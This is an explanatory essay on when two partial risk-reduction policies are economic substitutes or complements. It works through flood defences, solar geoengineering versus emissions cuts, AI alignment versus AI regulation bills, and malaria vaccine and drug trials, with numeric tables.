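# Substitutes and complements among partial policies for reducing risk

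## The question and the two examples

A partial policy reduces a risk but could not remove it alone at any realistic scale. Most policies against large risks are partial, and their supporters often disagree about whether two of them compete. Economists call two policies substitutes if more of one lowers the value of adding a little to the other, and complements if it raises that value. The relation matters whenever both policies must share limited money, staff or political attention.

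A common argument holds that if policy X leaves part of a problem untouched, it is not an alternative to policy Y and therefore cannot compete with it. In climate policy, people argue that solar geoengineering does not stop ocean acidification. Solar geoengineering cools the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere, but it does not remove the carbon dioxide that acidifies seawater. In debates about advanced AI, people argue that aligning one AI does not stop others from building unsafe ones. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and success at it gives a company no control over a careless rival.

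Both statements are true, but the conclusion also depends on a premise that people rarely state, that a policy competes with another only if it could replace it entirely. We can call this the whole-problem requirement. People can use it to reassure (solar geoengineering could never replace emissions cuts, so funding it takes nothing away from them) or to dismiss (it could never replace them, so it isn't worth pursuing). Barten dismisses alignment work this way in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, arguing that the world would need regulation even if alignment were solved, so people who want to prevent extinction should work on regulation. A commenter replied that an aligned AI would not remove the risk but would still make the world a lot safer. The commenter identified the weak point in the argument, since showing that a policy is not enough doesn't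 show that it is useless without a further argument about how the risk works.

Whether one policy could replace another and whether it lowers the other's value are separate questions. Suppose a river floods a town one year in ten, and each flood does $100 million of damage. A flood wall would cut the chance to one year in fifty. Putting the houses on stilts would halve the damage from any flood that still came. Neither could replace the other, since the wall is useless once water tops it and stilts do not keep water out of the streets. Yet the stilts save an average of $5 million a year without the wall and only $1 million a year with it. If they cost $2 million a year, the town should buy them only if it has no wall. A warning siren and a road out of the valley cannot replace each other either, but the road makes the siren worth more. So we cannot infer from the fact that one policy could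 not replace another whether it raises or lowers the other's value.

The word "substitute" adds to the confusion because economists use it differently from everyone else. The University of Exeter's *Solar radiation modification could reduce global temperatures*, a news release about a scientific briefing, describes solar geoengineering in its headline as "no substitute for reducing emissions". That is correct in everyday English, because solar geoengineering cannot replace emissions cuts. It could still be a substitute in the economist's sense, because most substitutes are imperfect and a policy can lower the value of another that it could never replace.

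One policy can also crowd out another, meaning that people do less of the second because the first exists or is expected. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement*, an article from a website about solar geoengineering, says that the technique could not substitute for emissions cuts and then considers whether it might undermine them anyway. Crowding out can happen even when the two policies are complements, if voters or governments misjudge them.

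### The climate example

The gases most responsible for warming stay in the air for anywhere from a decade to centuries, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The carbon dioxide emitted each year therefore adds to what remains from earlier years. Cutting emissions slows this buildup, and deep enough cuts halt it, but they do not undo past emissions. Removing carbon dioxide from the air is a separate measure. The decade from 2015 to 2024 was already about 1.2°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and the Royal Society puts the chance that current policies lead to more than 3°C of warming by 2100 at above one in three.

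Emissions cuts are also a partial policy, because they cannot cool the planet quickly. The slogan about acidification tends to obscure this. If the whole-problem requirement were sound, emissions cuts would not compete with solar geoengineering any more than solar geoengineering would compete with emissions cuts.

Solar geoengineering acts on incoming sunlight. In the best-understood version, aircraft or other carriers would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would require injecting roughly as much sulfur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. SRM360 says this would cool the planet faster than emissions cuts and at a lower direct cost, though the Royal Society cites estimates that the equipment and infrastructure might take a decade or more to develop.

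The evidence for this comes mainly from climate models, with volcanic eruptions as a partial check. It strongly supports the claim that coordinated worldwide use would lower the average temperature, but it is much weaker on the details. Recent estimates of how much material a given cooling would need differ by more than a factor of two. The Royal Society also warns that some regions could have worse changes in rainfall, though no one can say which.

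Two further facts carry most of the weight in any comparison with emissions cuts.

- **The carbon stays.** Solar geoengineering does not reduce the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) puts it. (Strictly, cooler land and oceans would absorb slightly more carbon dioxide, but the Royal Society still finds that the technique would not offset acidification.)
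- **The cooling does not last.** The particles drop out of the air within days to a year or so, and operators would have to keep replacing them. If net carbon dioxide emissions continued, they would also have to inject more over time just to hold the temperature steady.

Stopping suddenly is therefore dangerous. Within one to two decades, the climate would return to nearly the state it would have had without the particles. The harm would depend on how much warming the particles had been offsetting. The rebound would be small after a small intervention, but after many decades of heavy use on top of unchecked emissions, ecosystems would face in those one or two decades a warming that had built up over a much longer time. A gradual phase-out would reduce the harm, provided that someone was still able to carry it out.

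### The AI example

The comparison between climate change and AI has limits. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from a newsletter on AI, says that harm from both mostly comes in degrees, with no level of action that counts as "good enough". The one exception it makes is the point at which an AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point lies. It also notes that thermometers measure warming but nothing comparable measures AI risk, and that AI will probably move faster. A climate economist can roughly estimate how much one policy changes the value of the other. For AI, analysts have to rely much more on reasoning about how each policy reduces the risk.

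Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Alignment researchers work on training models and looking inside them. Holding a model back is a decision that research can inform and law can compel. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies such laws would bind, so his view of how much good developers can do by their own choices calls for some caution. He also points out that other companies can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and that well-directed AI systems could help defend against carelessly built ones. This matters for the slogan about aligning one AI, because alignment work at one company may lower the risk from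 others even though it cannot stop them.

Regulation of AI developers means binding rules on the companies that build advanced AI. Three kinds behave differently enough to need separate treatment.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is an example of a rule that requires safety methods. It obliges developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims, an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe in their title, *Trust but Verify*. The AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Current California law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics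 AI Safety Overview*. SB 53 is therefore a mild rule of this kind, because it does more to make companies show their methods than to make them adopt better ones.

**Rules that stop development.** In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to outlaw artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing it would be punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, though Casar stressed that it would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Before the November elections, Fortune's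 *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, but that does not mean a majority would vote for a ban.

**Rules that slow development.** Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, from "pacing", which means choosing how fast it goes. The nearest thing to a pacing law in Congress is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal whose sponsors released a discussion draft in the week ending December 4, 2026. The clause would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, require companies to set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the act the first bill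 to tackle pacing directly, and point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a very long time in this field.

These categories fit individual clauses better than whole bills. The SAFE AI Act would also require models to meet government safety standards, and the Sanders and Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause followed by a system of approvals. A bill that combines several kinds of policy may relate to alignment research in more than one way.

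Advocates of slowing AI are unusually open about their policy being partial. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put something more durable in place. Under the whole-problem requirement, such a cap doesn't compete with any other policy. But a year's delay could well make other safety work more or less valuable, and someone choosing between the cap and that work needs to know which.

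### Who needs the answer

Consider a foundation with $10 million to give, which learns that a larger donor has just put $100 million into alignment research. If alignment research and a particular rule are substitutes, the news weakens the case for paying people to campaign for that rule. If they are complements, it strengthens the case. A foundation that accepts the whole-problem requirement would treat the news as irrelevant to the campaign and could misjudge the grant in either direction. (Even substitutes can both deserve money. The larger donor has probably used up the best openings in alignment research as well.)

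Legislators face the same problem when they trade one clause for another. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents the sponsors' outline of the SAFE AI Act and includes Representative Don Beyer's invitation for further feedback. Suppose a colleague offers votes for the safety standards if the sponsors drop the pacing clause. The sponsors can see what they would directly lose. They also need to know whether the standards would do more good or less without the extra time, and they can't learn this from the fact that neither clause solves the whole problem.

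For a researcher choosing a career, the stakes are smaller but the choice is harder to reverse. Moses, who was already somewhat involved in Californian politics, began looking into AI safety legislation there after reading an estimate that only 15 people work on it full-time. Such a small number suggests that one more person could make a real difference. But it doesn't show whether progress by alignment researchers elsewhere makes an additional person working on legislation more or less useful, which also matters to someone who could do either job.

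## What makes two partial policies substitutes or complements

People who call policy X a substitute for policy Y may mean any of four things:

- X could replace Y entirely.
- X lowers Y's marginal value, meaning the extra risk reduction from a little more Y.
- An ideal planner who had X would choose less Y.
- People who have X in fact do less Y.

Economists usually use "substitutes" and "complements" in a sense close to the claim about marginal value. Each of the first three claims can hold without the one after it, even though the four sound as if each leads to the next.

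If a charity buys identical bed nets from two factories, either factory could replace the other, given enough orders. But while most children still lack a net, a net from one factory does not lower the value of a net from the other.

A fall in marginal value doesn't always change what a planner should do. In the flooded town, the wall reduced the value of putting houses on stilts from $5 million a year to $1 million. If the stilts cost $500,000 a year, the town should buy them with or without the wall. Planners who can adjust Y in small steps will usually choose less of it when its marginal value falls, but many choices are all or nothing. A planner may also choose less Y for an unrelated reason, such as having spent the budget on X. "Less" could mean less than the planner would choose without X, or less than governments do now.

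Whether two policies are substitutes or complements doesn't determine how people will respond to them. An old building code may still require stilts after a wall has made them a waste of money. Conversely, residents who feel safe because they have a siren may let the road out of the valley decay, even though the siren makes the road more valuable. Calculating marginal values can't show whether the prospect of solar geoengineering weakens emissions cuts in this way, because that depends on behavior.

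### A test with four numbers

To find out whether X lowers Y's marginal value, we need the risk in four cases: with neither policy, with X alone, with Y alone and with both. Suppose the chance of some catastrophe is 20 percent with neither, 12 percent with X alone and 14 percent with Y alone. We still need the chance with both to tell whether the policies are substitutes or complements.

| | If both leave 9% | If both leave 2% |
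|---|---|---|
| X's contribution without Y | 20 − 12 = 8 points | 20 − 12 = 8 points |
| X's contribution with Y | 14 − 9 = 5 points | 14 − 2 = 12 points |
| Interaction | −3 points | +4 points |
| Relation | substitutes | complements |

The interaction is the effect of the two policies together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the left column, the policies together remove 11 points of risk, while their separate effects of 8 and 6 points add up to 14, so the interaction is −3 points. The order of the policies doesn't matter, because Y's contribution also falls by 3 points, from 6 to 3, when X is already in place. The dividing line between substitutes and complements is a remaining risk of 6 percent with both policies in place, where neither policy affects the other's value.

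In both columns, X alone leaves a 12 percent risk and Y alone leaves 14 percent. Neither policy comes close to removing the risk, yet they are substitutes in one column and complements in the other. This refutes the whole-problem requirement, which is based on how much risk each policy leaves when used alone. Those amounts are the same in both columns.

Sometimes we don't need the fourth number. If X alone would remove 12 of the 20 points and Y alone would remove 11, the two together can't remove 23, so they must be substitutes. The same is true of any two policies that would each remove more than half of a risk, even if neither would come close to removing all of it.

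The opposite mistake is to infer that two policies are complements because neither is enough. Brian Greenwood, one of the researchers who tested a malaria vaccine together with preventive drugs, explained the combination by saying that "neither of them is perfect", according to Healio's *Data confirm vaccine-drug combo ‘drastically’ reduces malaria* (2023). That is a good reason to try them together, but it doesn't show that each works better alongside the other. In the left column of the table, both policies together are safer than either one alone, but each reduces risk by less once the other is in place.

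Most policies come in amounts, so the general form of the test uses calculus. Let R(x, y) be the risk that remains with amount x of one policy and y of the other. The marginal value of Y is −∂R/∂y, the rate at which risk falls as y grows. The policies are substitutes where ∂²R/∂x∂y is positive and complements where it is negative. (Economists usually write the test in terms of benefits instead of remaining risk, which reverses the signs.)

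Whether two policies are substitutes or complements can depend on how much of each is in place. A beach's first few lifeguards make a rescue boat more useful, but a beach with a lifeguard every ten meters hardly needs a boat. The four-number test measures only the net effect of going from none of each policy to the whole program, so it can miss a switch between complements and substitutes at levels in between. Someone deciding whether to expand two existing programs should treat today's levels as the "neither" case.

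### Perfect and imperfect substitutes

Perfect substitutes, like the nets from the two factories, can replace each other at a constant rate. The remaining risk depends only on the total x + ky, where x and y are the amounts of the two policies and k is that rate. Such policies lower each other's marginal value once the total has diminishing returns, for example when new nets start going to children who already have one. Most substitutes, like the flood wall and the stilts, are imperfect.

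Two policies can be complements even when one can easily replace the other. Suppose that spending x million dollars on policy X and y million on policy Y removes x + y + 2√(xy) points of risk, as long as that much risk remains. Spending $1 million on either alone removes 1 point, and spending $1 million on each removes 4. The policies are complements, because money spent on one removes more risk when money is also spent on the other. Yet spending $4 million on X alone would also remove 4 points, so X could replace Y at twice the total cost.

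### Why economists' definitions disagree

The economist Paul Samuelson opened a 1974 survey of the subject with an everyday example, which *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Re-switching of Techniques* (2019) quotes. Coffee and tea are substitutes because we can drink one or the other, while tea and lemon are complements because we want them together. Samuelson then warned that "the simplest things are often the most complicated to understand fully". His explanation for coffee and tea relies on one replacing the other, which may be why the whole-problem requirement feels natural.

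Under the older definition, from Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto, two goods are complements if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitors if having more of one lowers it. This is the test above with a consumer's utility in place of risk reduction. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, rejected this definition because utility numbers only rank a person's options. Applying any increasing function F to the utility u keeps the ranking, so F(u) is an equally legitimate measure of utility, but its cross-derivative is F′u_xy + F″u_x u_y instead of u_xy. F″ can have either sign and any size, so the choice of F can determine whether the same two goods count as complements or competitors.

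The same problem can arise with risk numbers. In the earlier example, the risk is 20 percent with neither policy, 12 percent with X alone and 14 percent with Y alone. If the risk with both is 8 percent, X removes 8 percentage points when used alone but only 6 when added to Y, so the policies are substitutes. Measured in proportions, X removes 40 percent of the risk when used alone and 43 percent of what Y leaves, so they are complements. The two scales disagree whenever the risk under both policies is between 6 and 8.4 percent.

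For a single all-or-nothing catastrophe, percentage points are the right scale, because cutting the chance by one point prevents the same expected harm whatever the initial chance was. According to Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya in *On Behavioral Complementarity and Its Implications*, Samuelson similarly proposed fixing a meaningful scale for utility, either money or the scale that economists use to describe choices under risk. Hicks and Allen's objection is strong for tea and lemon but much weaker for policies that we judge by the probability of one disaster.

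Whether two policies are substitutes or complements can depend on which outcome people care about. In *Ordinal Complementarity*, Almuzara, García-Vázquez and Mullins (2026) imagine that a child's later skill is the sum of present skill, extra investment in the child and luck, so skill and investment don't interact on that scale. But investment can raise high-school completion most among weaker students, since stronger ones would finish anyway, and college completion most among stronger students, since weaker ones are unlikely to finish either way. Skill and investment are then substitutes for high-school completion and complements for college completion.

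Almuzara and his coauthors therefore propose a stricter definition, under which two inputs are complements only if they raise each other's value on every scale that keeps the order of outcomes. In American data on children's cognitive skills, they found no consistent relation between skill and investment in early childhood, but for school-aged children the two came close to being substitutes on every scale. They add that someone who cares about only one outcome doesn't need the stricter test.

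Hicks and Allen replaced the definition based on marginal utility with one based on prices, which doesn't require a scale for utility. Suppose the price of Y rises and the buyer receives just enough extra income to stay equally well off. X is a substitute for Y if the buyer then chooses more X, and a complement if the buyer chooses less. But if X and Y are the only two goods, they are always substitutes under this definition, because a buyer who cuts back on one must have more of the other to stay equally well off.

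The price definition is a poor guide for someone comparing two policies. Suppose a town must hold expected flood deaths to a fixed number and can use only a siren and a road. If roads become more expensive, the town will build less road and rely more on the siren. The price definition therefore classes the two policies as substitutes, even if each makes the other more useful.

With three or more goods, some can be complements under the price definition, but whether two goods count as complements then depends on the other goods. Chambers and his coauthors use an example from Samuelson's survey in which sugar goes with both coffee and tea, but more strongly with coffee. Cheaper tea may lead people to switch from coffee and use less sugar overall, so tea and sugar don't count as complements even though sugar improves tea. Weinstein's *Direct Complementarity* shows that two of three investments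 can switch from substitutes to complements when a fund that mixes all three replaces the third, even though the investor's real options stay the same. *Complementarity Without Superadditivity*, by Berry, Haile and colleagues, shows that goods can be complements in what people buy without being worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

Chambers and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition should depend on the context. A seller who sets prices wants to know how purchases will respond, whereas a foundation or legislature that can directly add to one policy wants to know how much risk the addition would remove. Edgeworth's definition is the right one for the second question.

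### Insurance and prevention

The best-known application to risk is Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). They distinguished two things an owner can do besides buying insurance. "Self-insurance" reduces the loss if it happens, as a sprinkler does in a fire, and "self-protection" makes the loss less likely, as a lock does for theft. They found that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, while market insurance and self-protection can be complements.

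Full insurance lowers the value of a sprinkler to an owner who dislikes risk, if the premium equals the average loss the insurer expects to pay. A sprinkler reduces losses only when there is a fire, which would leave an uninsured owner poorest and most in need of money. The sprinkler is therefore worth more to that owner than the average loss it prevents. A fully insured owner gains only that average, through a lower premium.

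A lock and insurance can be complements or substitutes, depending on how likely the loss is to begin with. Suppose an owner has $100,000, might lose $75,000, and cares equally about equal percentage changes in wealth (logarithmic utility). If a lock cuts the chance of the loss from 50 to 40 percent, the uninsured owner would pay at most about $5,700 for it, while the insured owner saves $7,500 on the premium. Insurance makes the lock more valuable, so they are complements. If the lock instead cuts the chance from 11 percent to 1 percent, the insured owner still saves $7,500, but the uninsured owner would pay up to about $12,500. Insurance then makes the lock less valuable, so they are substitutes.

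The difference comes from people who buy the lock and suffer the loss anyway. If they are uninsured, the price of the lock comes out of the little they have left. This is a serious drawback when the chance of loss is 40 percent even with the lock, and a minor one when it is 1 percent.

This assumes that the insurer notices the lock and lowers the premium. If it charges the same premium either way, full insurance leaves the owner with nothing to gain from a lock. The terms of the contract can therefore turn locks and insurance from complements into substitutes, even when the lock and the burglars stay the same. Governments that set the terms of a policy may also have some power over whether it complements or substitutes for another.

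### What a trial can and cannot settle

Researchers rarely estimate all four numbers, even where they can run large experiments. A trial in Burkina Faso and Mali, whose main results appeared in 2021, shows how much they can learn from three. The researchers randomly assigned young children to three groups, and the analysis included 5,920 of them. One group received preventive drugs in four monthly courses each rainy season. Another received the malaria vaccine RTS,S, with three doses before the first season and a booster before each of the next two. The third group received both. The researchers used placebos and vaccines against other diseases to conceal which treatment each child received, and every child also got a bed net.

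| Group | Malaria cases per 1,000 child-years, over three years |
|---|---|
| Drugs only | 305 |
| Vaccine only | 278 |
| Both | 113 |
| Neither | no such group |

The combination clearly beat either measure alone. But Cairns, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *The duration of protection against clinical malaria*, point out that without a group that received neither, nobody can formally test for an interaction. It was reasonable to leave that group out, because its children would have gone without drugs that were already the standard of care in both countries, according to *Combining malaria vaccination with chemoprevention*.

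Call the missing number N. Measured by cases prevented, the two measures are substitutes if N is above 470, which is 305 plus 278 minus 113. Cairns and his coauthors cite an estimate that the drugs cut malaria by about 45 to 55 percent when Burkina Faso and the Gambia introduced them. If the drugs worked that well in the trial, N would have been between about 555 and 680. The vaccine and the drugs would then be substitutes, each preventing fewer cases when the other was present. This would be wrong only if the drugs had prevented less than 35 percent of cases, which seems unlikely because earlier studies put their effect at about 74 percent over a transmission season.

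It is less clear whether the two measures are substitutes or complements when their effects are measured in proportions. The vaccine cut cases by 63 percent among children who also got the drugs. If N was between 555 and 680, the vaccine would have cut cases by only 50 to 59 percent among children who did not get the drugs, which would make the two measures complements on this scale. If N was above about 750, they would be substitutes. N may have been that high, because the trial staff supervised the doses closely. Cairns and his coauthors found that the vaccine's effect among children on the drugs was similar to its effect in an earlier trial without the drugs, which suggests little interaction in proportional terms.

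The choice of scale may account for some of the talk of synergy. Over five years, combining the vaccine and the drugs reduced malaria by 57.7 percent compared with the drugs alone and 59 percent compared with the vaccine alone. VaccineNation's *tremendously exciting results in malaria combination trial* reports that the researchers found the reason for the "apparent synergy" unclear. Reductions this large are possible whether the combination prevents more or fewer cases than the sum of what each measure prevents alone.

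The measures could plausibly help each other. A child who has malaria when a course of drugs is due is treated for it and misses the course, so by preventing malaria the vaccine lets more children take the drugs on time. The measures could also plausibly overlap, since the vaccine can't prevent a case that the drugs have already prevented. The balance could shift as the children grow older. PATH's *Dramatic reductions in malaria cases and deaths continue over five years* describes plans for further follow-up, partly to learn whether having so few infections early in life leaves children with less natural immunity.

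A fourth group would still have left some uncertainty, because an estimate of an interaction combines four uncertain numbers. In a trial with four equal groups, its margin of error is about twice that of the average effect of one measure, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many people. Detecting an interaction is nearly impossible when the outcome is rare. The trial recorded only 11 deaths from malaria in the drugs group, 12 in the vaccine group and 3 in the group that got both.

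Ethics and cost don't always explain why a study omits the result with neither treatment. *Combining seasonal malaria chemoprevention with novel therapeutics for malaria prevention* also compares a combination only with each treatment alone, although it is a computer modeling study and could have simulated "neither" without leaving any child unprotected.

How much the gap matters depends on who is deciding. A health ministry that already provides the drugs doesn't need to know N, because it can see from the trial that adding the vaccine prevents about 190 cases per 1,000 child-years. N matters to a donor allocating scarce vaccine doses between regions with and without the drugs. On the estimates above, the vaccine would prevent roughly 280 to 400 cases per 1,000 child-years among children without the drugs. If malaria is equally common in both places, the donor should send the doses first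 to the region without the drugs.

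## Working out the relation from how each policy reduces the risk

Nobody can run even a three-group trial for a catastrophe that has never happened. We can often work out the relation between two policies anyway, from what we know about how each one reduces the risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the routes by which the harm could come about.
2. Mark which policy acts on which route, and on which part of it.
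3. Write down how the parts combine.
4. Compare what one policy saves without the other and with it.

Harm in the flooded town comes by one route, which has two parts, the chance of a flood and the loss when one comes. The wall reduces the chance and the stilts reduce the loss. Average yearly damage is the chance multiplied by the loss. It is $10 million with neither measure, $2 million with only the wall, $5 million with only the stilts and $1 million with both. Because the parts multiply, we can calculate the last figure from the other three without observing a town that has both measures.

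The third step is usually the hard one, because the same two policies can be substitutes or complements depending on whether their effects add, multiply or count only past some threshold.

### Policies that act on the same quantity

Emissions cuts and solar geoengineering both lower the temperature. Take a toy version with invented numbers, in which warming would reach 3 degrees with neither policy. Each unit of emissions cuts (m) takes off one degree, and so does each unit of solar geoengineering (g), so warming is 3 − m − g. Let the harm from heat be warming squared, which makes each extra degree worse than the one before. (Published climate models usually assume something similar, with estimated damages.)

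One unit of m alone lowers the harm from 9 to 4, a reduction of 5. If one unit of g is already in place, warming starts at 2 degrees, and the same unit of m lowers the harm from 4 to 1, a reduction of only 3. The policies are substitutes because whichever comes first removes the most damaging degree of warming, so the other removes a less damaging one.

In general, if h(T) is the harm at warming T, the cross-derivative from the earlier test is h″(T), the curvature of the harm, which is 2 in this example. If each additional degree did the same damage, the curvature would be zero and neither policy would affect the other's value, even though each could replace the other perfectly.

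Now suppose acidification adds harm of 3 − m, which solar geoengineering cannot reduce. A unit of m then reduces total harm by 6 without g and by 4 with it. Acidification makes emissions cuts more valuable, as people who raise this point rightly say, but by the same amount in both cases. The gap is still 2, so the policies are still substitutes.

A third kind of harm can reverse the result. Suppose the world also suffers a loss of 5 whenever warming exceeds 1.5 degrees, perhaps because an ice sheet starts an irreversible collapse. Neither policy alone brings warming below 2 degrees, so neither avoids this loss. Together they bring warming down to 1 degree and avoid the loss.

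| Harm | What m saves without g | What m saves with g | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 9 − 4 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | −2 |
| Acidification | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |
| Tipping loss | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | +5 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The same two policies, with the same effects on temperature, are now complements. When the total harm is the sum of separate harms, the total interaction is the sum of the interactions for each harm. A harm that only one of the policies affects contributes nothing to the interaction, so we can leave it out of that calculation, though we still need it to decide how much each policy is worth.

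The shortcut fails if the harms don't simply add. Coral, for instance, suffers from both heat and acidification. If a reef survives only when the water is both cool enough and not too acidic, cooling the water makes it more worthwhile to limit the acidity, so the two policies are complements for that reef. Acidification could therefore affect the relation, but showing that it does requires an argument like this one, and the fact that solar geoengineering doesn't reduce acidification isn't enough.

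The effect of the tipping loss also depends on where the threshold lies. If it were at 2.5 degrees, either policy alone would avoid the loss, so adding the other would not reduce it further. A unit of m would then save 11 without g and 4 with it, which makes the policies much stronger substitutes than heat alone did. If the threshold were at 0.5 degrees, the two policies together would not avoid the loss, so it would not affect the comparison. Someone who thought all three positions equally likely would expect the tipping loss to have no net effect on the relation between the policies, because the +5 and the −5 cancel.

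### Thresholds in an unknown place

People usually have a best guess about where a threshold lies and think positions further from it less and less likely. A logistic curve is a convenient way to represent this. Let x be how far our total effort is above or below the best guess, and let the chance of success be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose two policies each add 2 to x.

| Starting point | Neither | One policy | Both | First adds | Second adds |
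|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 10 points | 38 points |
| x = 0 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 38 points | 10 points |

The policies are complements when we start at −4 and substitutes when we start at 0. A policy makes the difference between failure and success only if the threshold lies in the stretch that the policy covers. When we start far below the best guess, the first policy moves us up so that the second can cover likely positions of the threshold. When we start at the best guess, the first policy covers most of the likely positions above it, so the second covers unlikely ones. Two equal steps on this curve are complements if one policy alone would leave the chance of success below 50 percent, and substitutes if it would bring the chance above 50 percent.

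So two advisers can agree on exactly what each policy does and still disagree about whether the policies are complements, because one is more pessimistic about the starting point. If they learn that someone else has funded the first policy, the pessimist should become keener on the second and the optimist less keen. An adviser who gives equal odds to the two starting points in the table should expect each policy to add 24 points whether or not the other is in place.

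When the initial chance of success is very low, two policies can be complements and still achieve little. From a starting point of −10, the two together raise the chance of success from under 0.01 percent to about 0.25 percent. The second adds many times more than the first, but perhaps neither is worth adopting.

Over the lower half of the curve, even policies that could replace each other at a constant rate are complements.

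### Backup barriers

Some policies back each other up, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a town has two flood pumps and either could keep it dry alone. Each fails in 40 percent of storms, for unrelated reasons, so both fail in 16 percent. Halving one pump's failures through better maintenance lowers this to 8 percent, and doing the same for the other pump lowers it to 4 percent. The first improvement lowers the risk by 8 percentage points and the second by 4, so they are substitutes. In proportional terms they are independent, because each halves the risk whether or not the other has been made.

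Many pairs of partial policies are substitutes because their effects multiply in this way, even though they don't look like barriers. The wall and the stilts are one such pair. Another is reducing electricity use and making electricity cleaner, because emissions are the amount of electricity multiplied by the carbon released per unit. In his reply to an article on solar geoengineering, published in Aldy and McLaren's *Solar Climate Intervention* (2021), the economist Joseph Aldy observes that investing in solar panels makes each investment in energy efficiency cut emissions by less, and vice versa. Governments commonly support both, and few people think that the overlap makes either a mistake.

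Policies can even be perfect substitutes when their effects multiply. Suppose each million dollars halves the failure rate of whichever pump the town spends it on. The remaining risk then depends only on the total number of halvings, so money for one pump replaces money for the other at a constant rate, even if one pump is electric and the other runs on diesel.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to extinction risks. A threat must get past three layers of defense to cause extinction: prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from becoming global; and resilience, which lets some people survive and recover. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that the threat gets past each layer. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, so they advise comparing how many times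 we could halve each one. Reducing one chance by a fixed amount, such as 10 percentage points, lowers the total more when the other two layers are weak.

Their example of a layer to neglect is the response to a large asteroid. Once such an asteroid has caused a catastrophe, the catastrophe will very probably become global and nobody can do much about it, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, they recommend putting substantial money into all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. This advice can hold even if the layers are substitutes in percentage points. They acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers, such as traffic restrictions that contain a pandemic but slow research on a treatment.

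#### When one cause disables both barriers

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose the town replaces its pumps with better ones that each fail in 10 percent of storms. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 1 percent. But suppose both depend on the same power line, which goes down in 5 percent of storms. Each pump still fails in 10 percent of storms overall, with the power line causing about half of its failures. Both fail in about 5.3 percent of storms, 5 percent because the power line goes down and about 0.3 percent because separate breakdowns coincide.

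Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It matters most when people rely on many barriers. Ten independent pumps that each fail in 1 percent of storms would all fail in one storm out of 10²⁰. If just 1 percent of each pump's failures came from something that disabled all ten, they would all fail in about one storm out of 10,000.

A common cause of failure makes barriers stronger substitutes. If the pumps fail independently, adding the second one lowers the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, a gain of 9 points. With the shared power line, the gain is only 4.7 points. Halving one pump's failure rate also no longer halves the risk. If mechanics prevent every failure of the first pump except those caused by the power line, its failure rate drops from 10 to 5 percent. But the chance that both pumps fail only drops from 5.3 to 5 percent, because the second pump fails too in the remaining cases.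 The formula of Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors is still correct here, because each chance in it is conditional on the threat having got past the earlier layers. But we can no longer assume that changing one of those chances leaves the others as they were.

A backup generator, by contrast, is a slight complement to the second pump, because it reduces the risk by 4.7 points when the town has one pump and by 5.0 points when it has two. Someone adding to existing barriers should therefore ask what could disable them all at once, since removing that cause can reduce the risk more than adding another barrier of the same kind.

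### How the choice of scale can reverse the answer

In the earlier test with four numbers, percentage points and proportions gave opposite answers when the combined risk fell between adding and multiplying. Real risks often do. The tutorial by VanderWeele and Knol (2014), *A Tutorial on Interaction*, written for researchers who study the causes of disease, gives the risk of lung cancer among people with and without two exposures:

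| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% |

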